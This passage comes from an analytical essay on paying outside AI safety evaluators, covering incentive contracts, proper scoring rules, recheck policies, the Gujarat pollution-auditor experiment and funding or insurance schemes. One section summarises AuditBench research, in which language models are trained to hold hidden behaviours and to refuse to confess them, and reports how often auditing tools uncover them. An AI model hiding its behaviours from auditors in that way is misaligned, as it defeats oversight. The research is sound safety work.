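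The cautious evaluator's rate is lower than the 0.25 it would get if the developer knew its γ. Any contract that compensates a cautious evaluator for risk overpays a bold one that signs it, and the overpayment grows with the square of the rate. The developer therefore keeps that rate low and gets less work from cautious evaluators. If four evaluators in five were bold, the cautious ones would get a rate of 0.08.

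Jullien, Salanié and Salanié (2001) study hidden risk aversion in *Screening Risk-Averse Agents Under Moral Hazard*. They consider a task that either succeeds or fails, and their conclusions carry over to pay that depends on a pass mark. More cautious agents always get weaker incentives, but they don't necessarily work less. Effort makes failure rarer and so reduces the risk, which gives a cautious agent another reason to work. In the LQG model, effort never changes the risk, so an evaluator with weaker incentives always works less.

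They also find that hidden risk aversion can cost the payer nothing, depending on the agents' outside option. In the menu above, the developer has to distort the contract meant for cautious evaluators if every evaluator's alternative is a safe salary. But if the alternative is a risky contract with a rate between 0.25 and 0.50, such as someone else's bounty, the developer can offer each type its ideal contract, and neither prefers the other's. A bold evaluator already does well from the bounty, so it isn't tempted by a contract with a low rate.

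A payer may be unable to offer a menu of contracts, for example because a procurement department insists on identical terms for everyone. Alonso Alvarez, Ekren and Huang (2026), in *Principal-agent problems with adverse selection*, consider a payer who can offer only one contract to an agent whose cost of effort is hidden. The payer has to infer the agent's type from the results as they arrive. The best contract then depends on the results, the payer's current belief about the type and what each type still stands to earn. The simple linear formula no longer applies, because the contract is no longer a function of the final signal alone.

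In their comparison, a menu is at least as good for the payer as a single contract if each type must be willing to sign after learning its cost. If the agent signs before learning its cost, a single contract can beat the menu, because the contract has to be acceptable only on average. A developer could sign up evaluators before they see the model and learn how hard it is to test. Some would then regret signing, so the arrangement works only if they can't walk away.

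### When an evaluator can't owe money

Every contract in the menu still allows negative pay, as does the contract for three evaluators with γ_P = 3. Under the latter, an evaluator whose outside option is zero receives average pay of 0.35 with a standard deviation of 0.61, so it owes the developer money about 28 percent of the time. If money is measured in units of $100,000, its average debt in those cases is about $38,000. An outside option of 1 raises the fixed sum and reduces the probability of debt to 1.3 percent.

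Setting the negative payments to zero would cost the developer about 0.107 per evaluator, half of its net value of 0.214, even if the evaluators kept working as before. They would work less, because an evaluator that expects to be paid nothing gains little from another finding.

In the simplest case to calculate, one evaluator with γ = c = ν = 1 and no outside income is paid half the signal and chooses its effort once. A floor of zero on its pay cuts that effort from 0.5 to 0.25. The developer's net value drops from 0.25 to about −0.02, so the developer would do better to pay nothing and get no extra work.

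*A Continuous-Time Dynamic Contracting Problem with Limited Liability and Finite Horizon* (Bovo, De Angelis and Villeneuve, 2026) designs the contract around the floor from the start by adding limited liability to Holmstrom and Milgrom's model. The payer is risk-neutral, and the agent has CARA preferences and adjusts effort continuously. The value the agent can still expect from the contract rises after good results and falls after bad ones. If it reaches zero, the payer can no longer threaten a penalty, and the agent stops working.

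To make this less likely, the payer promises the agent at signing more than its outside option is worth. Bovo and colleagues call this premium a "Golden Hello", and it grows with the length of the contract. The own-signal rate starts below the standard 1/(1 + γcν²), so that early bad luck doesn't empty the account, and rises to that level at the deadline, when little time is left for anything to go wrong. Before the deadline, the rate is also higher for an agent with a larger balance.

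Even with these precautions, the agent may stop early. In AI evaluation, an evaluator is most likely to exhaust its balance when it finds few flaws, perhaps because the model is well protected or because its flaws are well hidden. If the flaws are well hidden, the developer would lose its tester when it needed more testing.

### The developer and rare, large harms

The developer also has a risk-aversion coefficient, γ_P. In the model of Ben Tahar and colleagues, it applies only to the uncertainty in results minus pay. The formula has no term for the harm from a flaw that everyone missed, so raising γ_P does not express concern about such a catastrophe.

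Raising γ_P therefore does little for safety. In the earlier example with three identical evaluators, even extreme risk aversion raised effort only from 0.5 to 0.6, and with accuracy scores it lowered effort to 0.4. A developer that raised γ_P because it feared a disaster could end up with less testing.

Variance is also a poor measure of rare disasters. Suppose a developer with $6 billion of equity and a risk tolerance of $1 billion faces a 1-in-10,000 chance of losing $10 billion. The mean-variance formula puts the cost of this risk at about $6 million, while the exact CARA calculation gives $1.16 billion. The larger figure shouldn't be taken literally, because exponential utility is very sensitive to extreme losses, but the gap shows that variance is a poor guide to such a risk.

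The company also can't lose more than it has. If bankruptcy limits its loss to $6 billion, the exact figure drops from $1.16 billion to about $39 million, and the remaining $4 billion of harm falls on other people. Even without bankruptcy, the company might never pay for much of the harm a dangerous model causes.

A more direct way to include such harm is through the value of the evaluator's work. If a unit of effort is worth v, the best rate for a single evaluator becomes

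b = v/(1 + γcν²).

Suppose a unit of effort is worth $100,000 to the developer and also lowers the chance of a $1 billion harm to outsiders by 1 in 10,000. That reduction is worth another $100,000 on average, so v doubles. With γ = c = ν = 1, the best rate rises from 0.5 to 1, and effort doubles. A developer that counts only its own benefit will choose 0.5 whatever its attitude to risk. v is the right quantity to estimate, although the estimate has to be a judgement because nobody knows how much an hour of testing reduces the chance of a disaster.

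### Pay that flattens out

A payer that especially fears bad outcomes may also want a different shape of contract. Someone is averse to downside risk if, between two gambles with the same average and variance, they prefer the one without the long tail of losses. Sinclair-Desgagné and Spaeter (2016), in *Incentive Contracts and Downside Risk Sharing*, prove that such a payer should offer pay that is roughly concave in performance, rising steeply when results are poor and more slowly when they are good. The more averse the payer is to downside risk compared with the agent, the closer the best contract is to a truly concave one.

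For a test with ten planted flaws, a developer might pay $15,000 for each of the first five found and $5,000 for each of the rest, instead of $10,000 for every flaw. An evaluator that finds three flaws instead of five then earns $30,000 less, while one that finds eight instead of ten earns $10,000 less. The incentive to find more flaws is strongest when few have been found, which suits such a developer because a poor evaluation is the outcome it fears most.

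If pay can't be negative, the best contract pays nothing below some threshold. Above it, pay is roughly concave, and closer to concave than it would be without the floor at zero. Since the floor protects the agent from the worst outcomes, the payer can expose the agent to more downside risk elsewhere.

Under CARA, the theorem's condition requires the payer to be at least as risk-averse as the agent. A large AI developer is far less risk-averse than a freelancer, so it has no reason of its own to offer concave pay. Sinclair-Desgagné and Spaeter have more cautious payers in mind, such as patients, company boards with a duty of care, and food safety regulators, so the result is more relevant to a contract written on the public's behalf.

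Their model also has the agent choose its effort once. When both sides have CARA preferences and the agent can adjust its effort as results come in, Holmstrom and Milgrom's argument still makes linear pay optimal, however risk-averse the payer is. The two results don't conflict, because a straight line counts as concave. Over a long contract, though, a strictly concave schedule gives an evaluator that finds five flaws in the first week much less reason to look for a sixth.

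That drawback is greatest when the last flaws are the hardest to find. A concave contract then pays least for the work that takes longest, and a rare disaster may well start with such a flaw. Concave pay is therefore better suited to routine checks, where the main danger is careless work, than to searching for flaws nobody has seen before.

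## Paying for accuracy instead, and changing who pays

In the LQG model, working harder raises an evaluator's signal on average. This fits a search for flaws, where a team that searches longer usually finds more, but not a judgement about whether an AI system is dangerous. Careful testing should raise an evaluator's estimate of the danger if the system is dangerous and lower it if the system is safe.

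Suppose half of all models like the one under test have a hidden flaw. An evaluator that does no work puts the chance of a flaw at 50 percent. Testing moves its estimate to 80 percent or 20 percent, equally often, so its average estimate is still 50 percent. A contract that pays a fixed rate for each percentage point in the reported chance of a flaw therefore pays the same on average whether or not the evaluator tests. However high the rate, the evaluator has no financial reason to test, and it has a reason to exaggerate the chance of a flaw.

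Testing makes the report more precise, so pay has to depend on how close the report comes to the truth. Counting correct verdicts on planted flaws is a crude way to measure this because it ignores how sure the evaluator is. Economists have studied how to pay experts for research the payer can't observe since at least *Delegated Expertise* (Demski and Sappington, 1987). *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (Liu and Saona, 2026) reviews the later work, including a 1989 model by Osband in which a forecaster buys precision at a constant price per unit.

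### The quadratic scoring rule

A proper scoring rule pays for a stated probability in such a way that honesty gives the highest average pay. The best-known example is the quadratic rule. Let r be the reported probability of a flaw, and let x be 1 if there is a flaw and 0 if there isn't. Then

pay = B[1 − (r − x)²],

where B is the largest possible payment. An evaluator with belief q that reports it honestly earns B[1 − q(1 − q)] on average. That is 0.75B at a belief of 50 percent and 0.84B at 80 or 20 percent, so the testing raises expected pay by 0.09B. If the work costs the evaluator $10,000, B must exceed $10,000/0.09, or about $111,000.

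This is expensive for $10,000 of work, because an evaluator that does nothing and reports 50 percent still collects about $83,000. The developer could recover that money with a negative fixed sum, but only from an evaluator that can afford to owe money.

A fixed prize for the right verdict gives a much stronger incentive for the same maximum payment. Testing raises the chance of a correct verdict from 50 to 80 percent, which adds 0.3B to the expected payment from a prize of B, so a prize of just over $33,000 is enough. Liu and Saona describe a similar general result for a risk-neutral evaluator. When payments have a floor and a ceiling and the payer knows what the research can reveal, the rule with the strongest incentive offers only two options, and the evaluator switches between them at its starting belief.

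The two prizes should be equal only if the starting belief is 50 percent. If one model in ten has a flaw, equal prizes give the evaluator no reason to warn the developer until it is more than 50 percent sure of a flaw. It would still answer "safe" even if its tests had raised the probability of a flaw from 10 to 40 percent. Paying $90,000 for a correct warning and $10,000 for a correct all-clear removes this bias, because an evaluator that has done no work then expects $9,000 from either answer.

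Even then, the developer can't tell an evaluator that is 60 percent sure from one that is 99 percent sure. The developer may also not know how much the evaluator could learn. *Optimal Scoring Rule Design under Partial Knowledge* (2021) shows that the quadratic rule and a logarithmic rule are the strongest in some such settings.

A developer can also use scoring rules to pay for precise measurements. Suppose an evaluator estimates how often an attack works, and the developer scores the estimate against one fresh attempt. For an attack that works half the time, an estimate based on n attempts earns 0.25B/n less on average than the true rate would. If each attempt costs $10 and B is $100,000, the evaluator will make 50 attempts. To get 100, the developer has to raise B to $400,000. Neyman (2024), in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, studies a similar expert, who can flip a biased coin as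 often as they like at a fixed cost per flip before predicting the next flip. The thesis gives an index of the expert's error under any proper rule and finds the rule with the smallest error.

### Risk aversion and lottery tickets

The quadratic rule makes honesty the best policy only for someone indifferent to risk. A report near 50 percent earns almost the same whatever the truth is, so a cautious evaluator can insure itself by sounding less sure than it is. Under CARA, the best report r for a belief q satisfies

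q(1 − r)/[(1 − q)r] = e^(γB(2r − 1)).

With γB = 2 and a belief of 0.8, the evaluator reports about 0.67. The value of doing the work also falls, from 0.09B to 0.05B.

A developer that knows γ can use the equation to recover the evaluator's belief from its report. But γ is hard to estimate. If γB is 1 but the developer assumes it is 2, the same evaluator reports 0.72 and the developer concludes that the evaluator's belief is 0.86.

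Changing the payment is another option. Liu and Saona prove that a rule is honest for a CARA evaluator exactly when the rule is proper after each payment s is converted into its utility, −e^(−γs). Applied to the quadratic rule, this gives

pay = −(1/γ) ln[e^(−γB) + (1 − e^(−γB))(r − x)²],

which still lies between zero and B. It also requires the developer to know γ.

Paying in lottery tickets avoids that requirement. The evaluator receives either B or nothing, and its chance of winning B is its score, 1 − (r − x)². Anyone who prefers more money to less wants the highest chance of winning, and honest reporting gives them that chance. Economists call this a binarized scoring rule. *M Equilibrium* (2018) used a version of it in an experiment and credits it to Hossain and Okui. In *The Fake News Effect* (2020), for instance, participants earned points that raised their chance of a $10 bonus.

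The table compares the rules for γB = 2 and the same testing as before.

| Payment rule | Report at a belief of 0.8 | Value of doing the work | Average payment after the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic | 0.67 | 0.05B | 0.82B |
| Quadratic, adjusted for γ | 0.80 | 0.13B | 0.75B |
| Lottery tickets | 0.80 | 0.13B | 0.84B |
| B for the right verdict, otherwise nothing | "Flawed" | 0.31B | 0.80B |

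The adjusted rule and the lottery are worth the same to the evaluator, but the lottery costs the developer 0.09B more because the evaluator bears the extra risk of the draw. This 0.09B is what the developer pays for not knowing γ.

The fixed prize for a correct verdict also keeps CARA evaluators honest at every level of risk aversion. Liu and Saona show that it is essentially the only rule without a lottery that does so, apart from paying the same whatever the evaluator reports. But the prize reveals only which answer the evaluator thinks is more likely.

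*The Fake News Effect* notes that lotteries require people to treat probabilities linearly, so that going from an 80 to an 84 percent chance is worth as much as going from 50 to 54. *Identification of misreported beliefs* (2021) reports that experimenters disagree about how well people handle lotteries whose odds are themselves uncertain. It also points out that the prize must be worth as much to the winner in either state. An evaluator that expects to lose business if the model proves dangerous would value the money more in that case, so its reports would lean towards danger.

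It would also be hard to persuade a small nonprofit to accept a large all-or-nothing prize. Splitting the money over many test models may be simpler. With 20 independent models and a γB of 0.1 for each, an evaluator with a belief of 0.8 reports 0.79 under the ordinary quadratic rule, so the developer doesn't need to know γ or use a lottery.

### Establishing the truth

All these rules require somebody to find out eventually whether the evaluator was right. If the flaw is planted, the answer is known in advance. In 2025, Marks and co-authors ran an exercise in which four teams audited a model with a planted flaw. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) have since built a much larger test, *AuditBench*, from 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight language model. They trained each version to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret geopolitical loyalty, and then trained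 it not to confess.

An investigator built on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, questioned each version and submitted ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. At least one guess was right in 35.5 percent of runs when the investigator could only chat with the model being tested. The best extra tool used a second AI system to write varied texts for that model to continue, and raised the figure to 58.0 percent. A stronger investigator might well do better.

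The score depended heavily on how the researchers planted the flaw. With the best tool, the investigator succeeded in 87 percent of runs on models that learned the behaviour from documents describing it and were trained less strongly against confessing. Most of the tool's advantage disappeared on models that learned it from example conversations and were trained more strongly against confessing. A developer could therefore raise or lower an evaluator's pay by choosing how to plant the flaws, so the contract should specify the mix of methods.

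Different methods also found different flaws. Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing tool, helped the investigator identify excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 for chat alone. But for the model's hidden concern with animal welfare, the transcripts reduced the number of successful runs from 60 to 37. A test with only a few kinds of planted flaw could therefore rank two evaluators in the wrong order.

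AuditBench measures tools and would need changes before anyone used it to set evaluators' pay. Every model in it has a hidden behaviour, so an evaluator that always answered "flawed" would never be wrong. A developer would have to include some clean models. AuditBench also allows too many guesses, because someone who knew the list of 14 behaviours could name ten at random and be right 71 percent of the time, which beats the best tool. Sheshadri and colleagues have published the list, so the developer would also have to plant new flaws.

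Repeat checks are the alternative when nobody has an answer key. A second evaluator reruns a random sample of the first one's tests, and the first one's pay depends on how closely the results agree. This works for measurements such as an attack's success rate, but less well for judgements, because two evaluators with the same blind spot will agree and both earn the bonus.

Some annotation tasks have no right answer. In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) study people who choose the better of two chatbot answers, where honest annotators may disagree. They propose checking whether annotators are consistent with their own earlier choices, because their model assumes that careless annotators answer at random. This check would not work for safety verdicts, because an evaluator that always writes "safe" without looking is also consistent.

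Their results on the number of checks, which are more useful here, measure how much the payer loses compared with seeing quality directly. If pay is linear in the average checked quality, the loss shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of checks, and no other contract shrinks it at a faster rate. With a bonus for passing a threshold, the loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√(n log n). Going from 10 checks to 40 therefore cuts the loss by a factor of about 4 with linear pay and about 2.5 with a threshold bonus. This assumes that quality can vary continuously. If the annotator can choose only between a few levels of effort, a threshold bonus does better.

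### Checking further only when necessary

A full recheck of an evaluation could cost more than the evaluation. With the two-stage checks in *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation*, a developer would do the full recheck only when a cheap first signal warrants it.

Suppose careful work costs an evaluator $10,000, and a $20,000 recheck reveals for certain whether the evaluator did it. The developer can also read the test logs for free. They look suspicious 10 percent of the time after careful work and 60 percent after careless work. The evaluator is indifferent to risk, can't owe money, and loses its fee if a recheck finds careless work.

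| When the developer rechecks | Fee needed | Average cost of rechecks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always | $10,000 | $20,000 | $30,000 |
| At random, 71 percent of the time (the cheapest random rate) | $14,100 | $14,100 | $28,300 |
| Only when the logs look suspicious | $16,700 | $2,000 | $18,700 |

The fee rises in the last row because a careless evaluator now goes undetected 40 percent of the time, but the developer saves far more on rechecks than it spends on the higher fee.

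In theory, random checks could be almost free. The developer could recheck one job in a hundred and pay $1 million for passing and nothing otherwise. The average payment would still be $10,000, and rechecks would cost $200 per job. *Adaptive Contracts* treats this as a defect of the model, because the developer could always save a little more by checking less often and promising more for passing. One remedy is to require that passing a check never pays more than not being checked, as in the table. The other is to assume that the developer can't commit to a checking rate.

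A commitment to recheck an evaluator's work is hard to keep. Once the evaluator has done the work, a developer that trusts its contract expects the recheck to find nothing and would rather save the money. The developer could solve this by paying an outsider in advance to do the rechecks.

The best policy is easy to calculate with one rough signal but hard to find in general. *Adaptive Contracts* proves that a computer can find it efficiently if the evaluator has only a few possible actions, or if the two signals are independent for any given action and the payer wants the evaluator to take the most costly action. Without such conditions, even finding an approximately optimal contract is NP-hard, so no efficient method is likely to exist.

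For safety evaluations, the logs are a better basis than the verdict for deciding when to recheck. If a developer rechecks only warnings, an evaluator that has cut corners can avoid a recheck by reporting "no problems found".

A developer may also undermine a bonus if it can stop the contract at any time. *Anytime Contracts for AI Services* gives the example of a customer who offers a bonus for a perfect record but leaves after the first failure. The provider never collects the bonus, so it has no reason to do good work. An accuracy bonus for evaluators should therefore cover a fixed set of cases or pay for partial results.

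### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The best evidence on paying for accurate reports comes from environmental auditing. Since 1996, highly polluting plants in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to hire private auditors, who visit three times a year, measure pollution and report to the state regulator. The plants chose and paid these auditors. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different system over two years.

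The study covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. Duflo and colleagues randomly chose about half for the new system, which had four parts:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, or about $900, which was enough to cover the work. Plants under the old system reported paying about 24,000 rupees, less than the estimated cost of taking the measurements.
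- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20 percent of the readings without warning, typically within about ten days.
- In the second year, pay depended on how well an auditor's readings matched these back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The average fee stayed at 45,000 rupees, so the auditors competed for shares of a fixed total, as they would under the LQG accuracy contract for an extremely risk-averse payer. However, the accuracy measure averaged the signed differences between audits and back-checks, so a reading that was too high for one pollutant could cancel one that was too low for another. Squaring the differences before averaging them would have prevented this.

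Near the end of the second year, the researchers also back-checked plants under the old system. For particulate air pollution, auditors had reported that 93 percent of those plants met the legal limit, but the back-checks found that only 41 percent did. Auditors reported 73 percent of plants as just under the limit, at 75 to 100 percent of it, while the back-checks found 19 percent in that range. Across all pollutants, about 29 percent of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance.

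The new system reduced false reports of compliance by about 80 percent, to roughly 5 percent of readings. But auditors still reported 39 percent of plants as just under the particulate limit, compared with 14 percent in the back-checks.

Some firms audited plants under both systems at once, and they reported compliance 18 percentage points less often under the new one. So the improvement didn't come merely from attracting more honest auditors. Higher income alone doesn't explain it either, since a firm had the same income whichever plant it was visiting.

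About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system than at plants under the old one. Nearly all of the reduction was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute this pattern to the regulator, which rarely imposed its harshest penalties on plants slightly over a limit but usually did on those more than ten times over. The size of the effect is less certain than its direction, because a few extremely dirty plants under the old system account for part of it. Capping the top 1 percent of readings reduces the estimate to 0.11.

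The experiment doesn't show which of the four changes mattered most, because every plant under the new system got all four. The accuracy bonus began a year later than the rest, so there is some evidence about its separate effect. Reported pollution at these plants had been falling during the first year, then rose by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus began, while reports under the old system stayed flat. This suggests that the bonus made reports more truthful. But the researchers didn't assign the bonus at random, and the estimate depends on how they model the trend.

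They also argue that some of the parts wouldn't work alone. Without checks, an auditor can accept a higher fee and still report inaccurately. An auditor that depends on plants for its next job still gains from a reputation for leniency, even if somebody occasionally checks its readings.

Gujarat adopted much of the system in 2015. According to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, software now assigns auditors at random and plants pay a fixed fee. 3ie, a nonprofit that supported the study, adds that academic auditors recheck the audits. Neither organisation lists an accuracy bonus among the reforms.

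An AI developer could copy the back-checks most easily for results that another team can reproduce, such as a score on a hacking test. A judgement about a model's hidden motives would be harder to back-check, because it isn't a number from a standard instrument, as a pollution reading is. Gujarat also had a regulator that could cut off a plant's electricity. It had 42 audit firms in the first year, and random assignment would achieve less in a field where only two or three teams can do a particular evaluation.

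### Who else could pay?

In Gujarat, the auditors stopped depending on the plants for work. Several proposals would do something similar for AI evaluators. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) suggests a common fund that would choose and pay the assessors. Each leading developer might contribute 0.05 percent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, a contribution of roughly $10 million to $50 million by the paper's estimate. An independent nonprofit would run the fund and rotate assessors between companies.

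A fund of this size could also pay for planted flaws and repeat checks, which are too expensive for a single small contract. It would pay for evaluations of many models, so luck in any one result could matter less.

With the fund, an evaluator would no longer depend on one company, but would still depend on the industry. The contributors might all prefer lenient assessors, and they could threaten to leave together if contributions were voluntary. Koivula and Tlaie want the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own association, to start the fund, which makes this risk more serious. The companies would also still control access to their models. A legal duty to contribute and to give the fund's assessors access would deal with both problems.

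Rotation also has a drawback when auditors need time to learn about a client. Duflo and colleagues suggest that assignments should last longer than a year in such cases. The same reasoning applies to an AI evaluator that spends weeks learning a company's internal systems.

Another proposal is to license private verifiers. *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, by Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes the idea, describes a system in which the government sets safety goals and licenses private organisations to check whether AI systems meet them. Companies would volunteer for the checks in return for a trusted label and more legal certainty. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* reports that Connecticut has created a pilot with up to five verifiers and that a similar bill failed in California. The FRONTIER Act, proposed in Congress, would require the largest developers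 to hire licensed verifiers.

AI Frontiers objects that developers would typically choose and pay their verifiers under these schemes. Gujarat's old system suggests that a licence doesn't solve this problem. Its auditors needed relevant degrees and a new certificate every two years, could audit a plant for at most three years in a row, and risked losing their certificate for false reports. They still misreported on a large scale. But the government could instead assign licensed verifiers at random and set their fees, as Gujarat now does.

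As an alternative, AI Frontiers prefers compulsory liability insurance. An insurer loses money on claims if it underestimates a developer's risk and loses the customer if it overestimates the risk, so it wants an accurate evaluation. It could pay evaluators by a scoring rule without caring which answer they gave. Kahn (2026), in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*, reports that a specialist AI insurer has already donated to AVERI, an institute founded by Miles Brundage to promote outside audits.

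Insurers may not be able to do this job yet. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* reports that insurers lack data on how often AI causes losses and how large those losses are, and that some are excluding AI from their policies. Without such data, an insurer also can't easily tell whether its evaluators were accurate. Planted flaws would help it check their accuracy, but wouldn't show how often real accidents happen.

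Insurance also covers losses only up to a limit. Like a developer that could go bankrupt, an insurer has no financial reason to prevent harm beyond that limit. If a policy pays at most $1 billion and an accident would cause $10 billion of harm, preventing the accident is worth only a tenth as much to the insurer as to society. CSIS proposes a federal backstop for catastrophic losses that private insurers can't absorb. The backstop might persuade insurers to enter the market, but they wouldn't pay any more to prevent losses above their limit.
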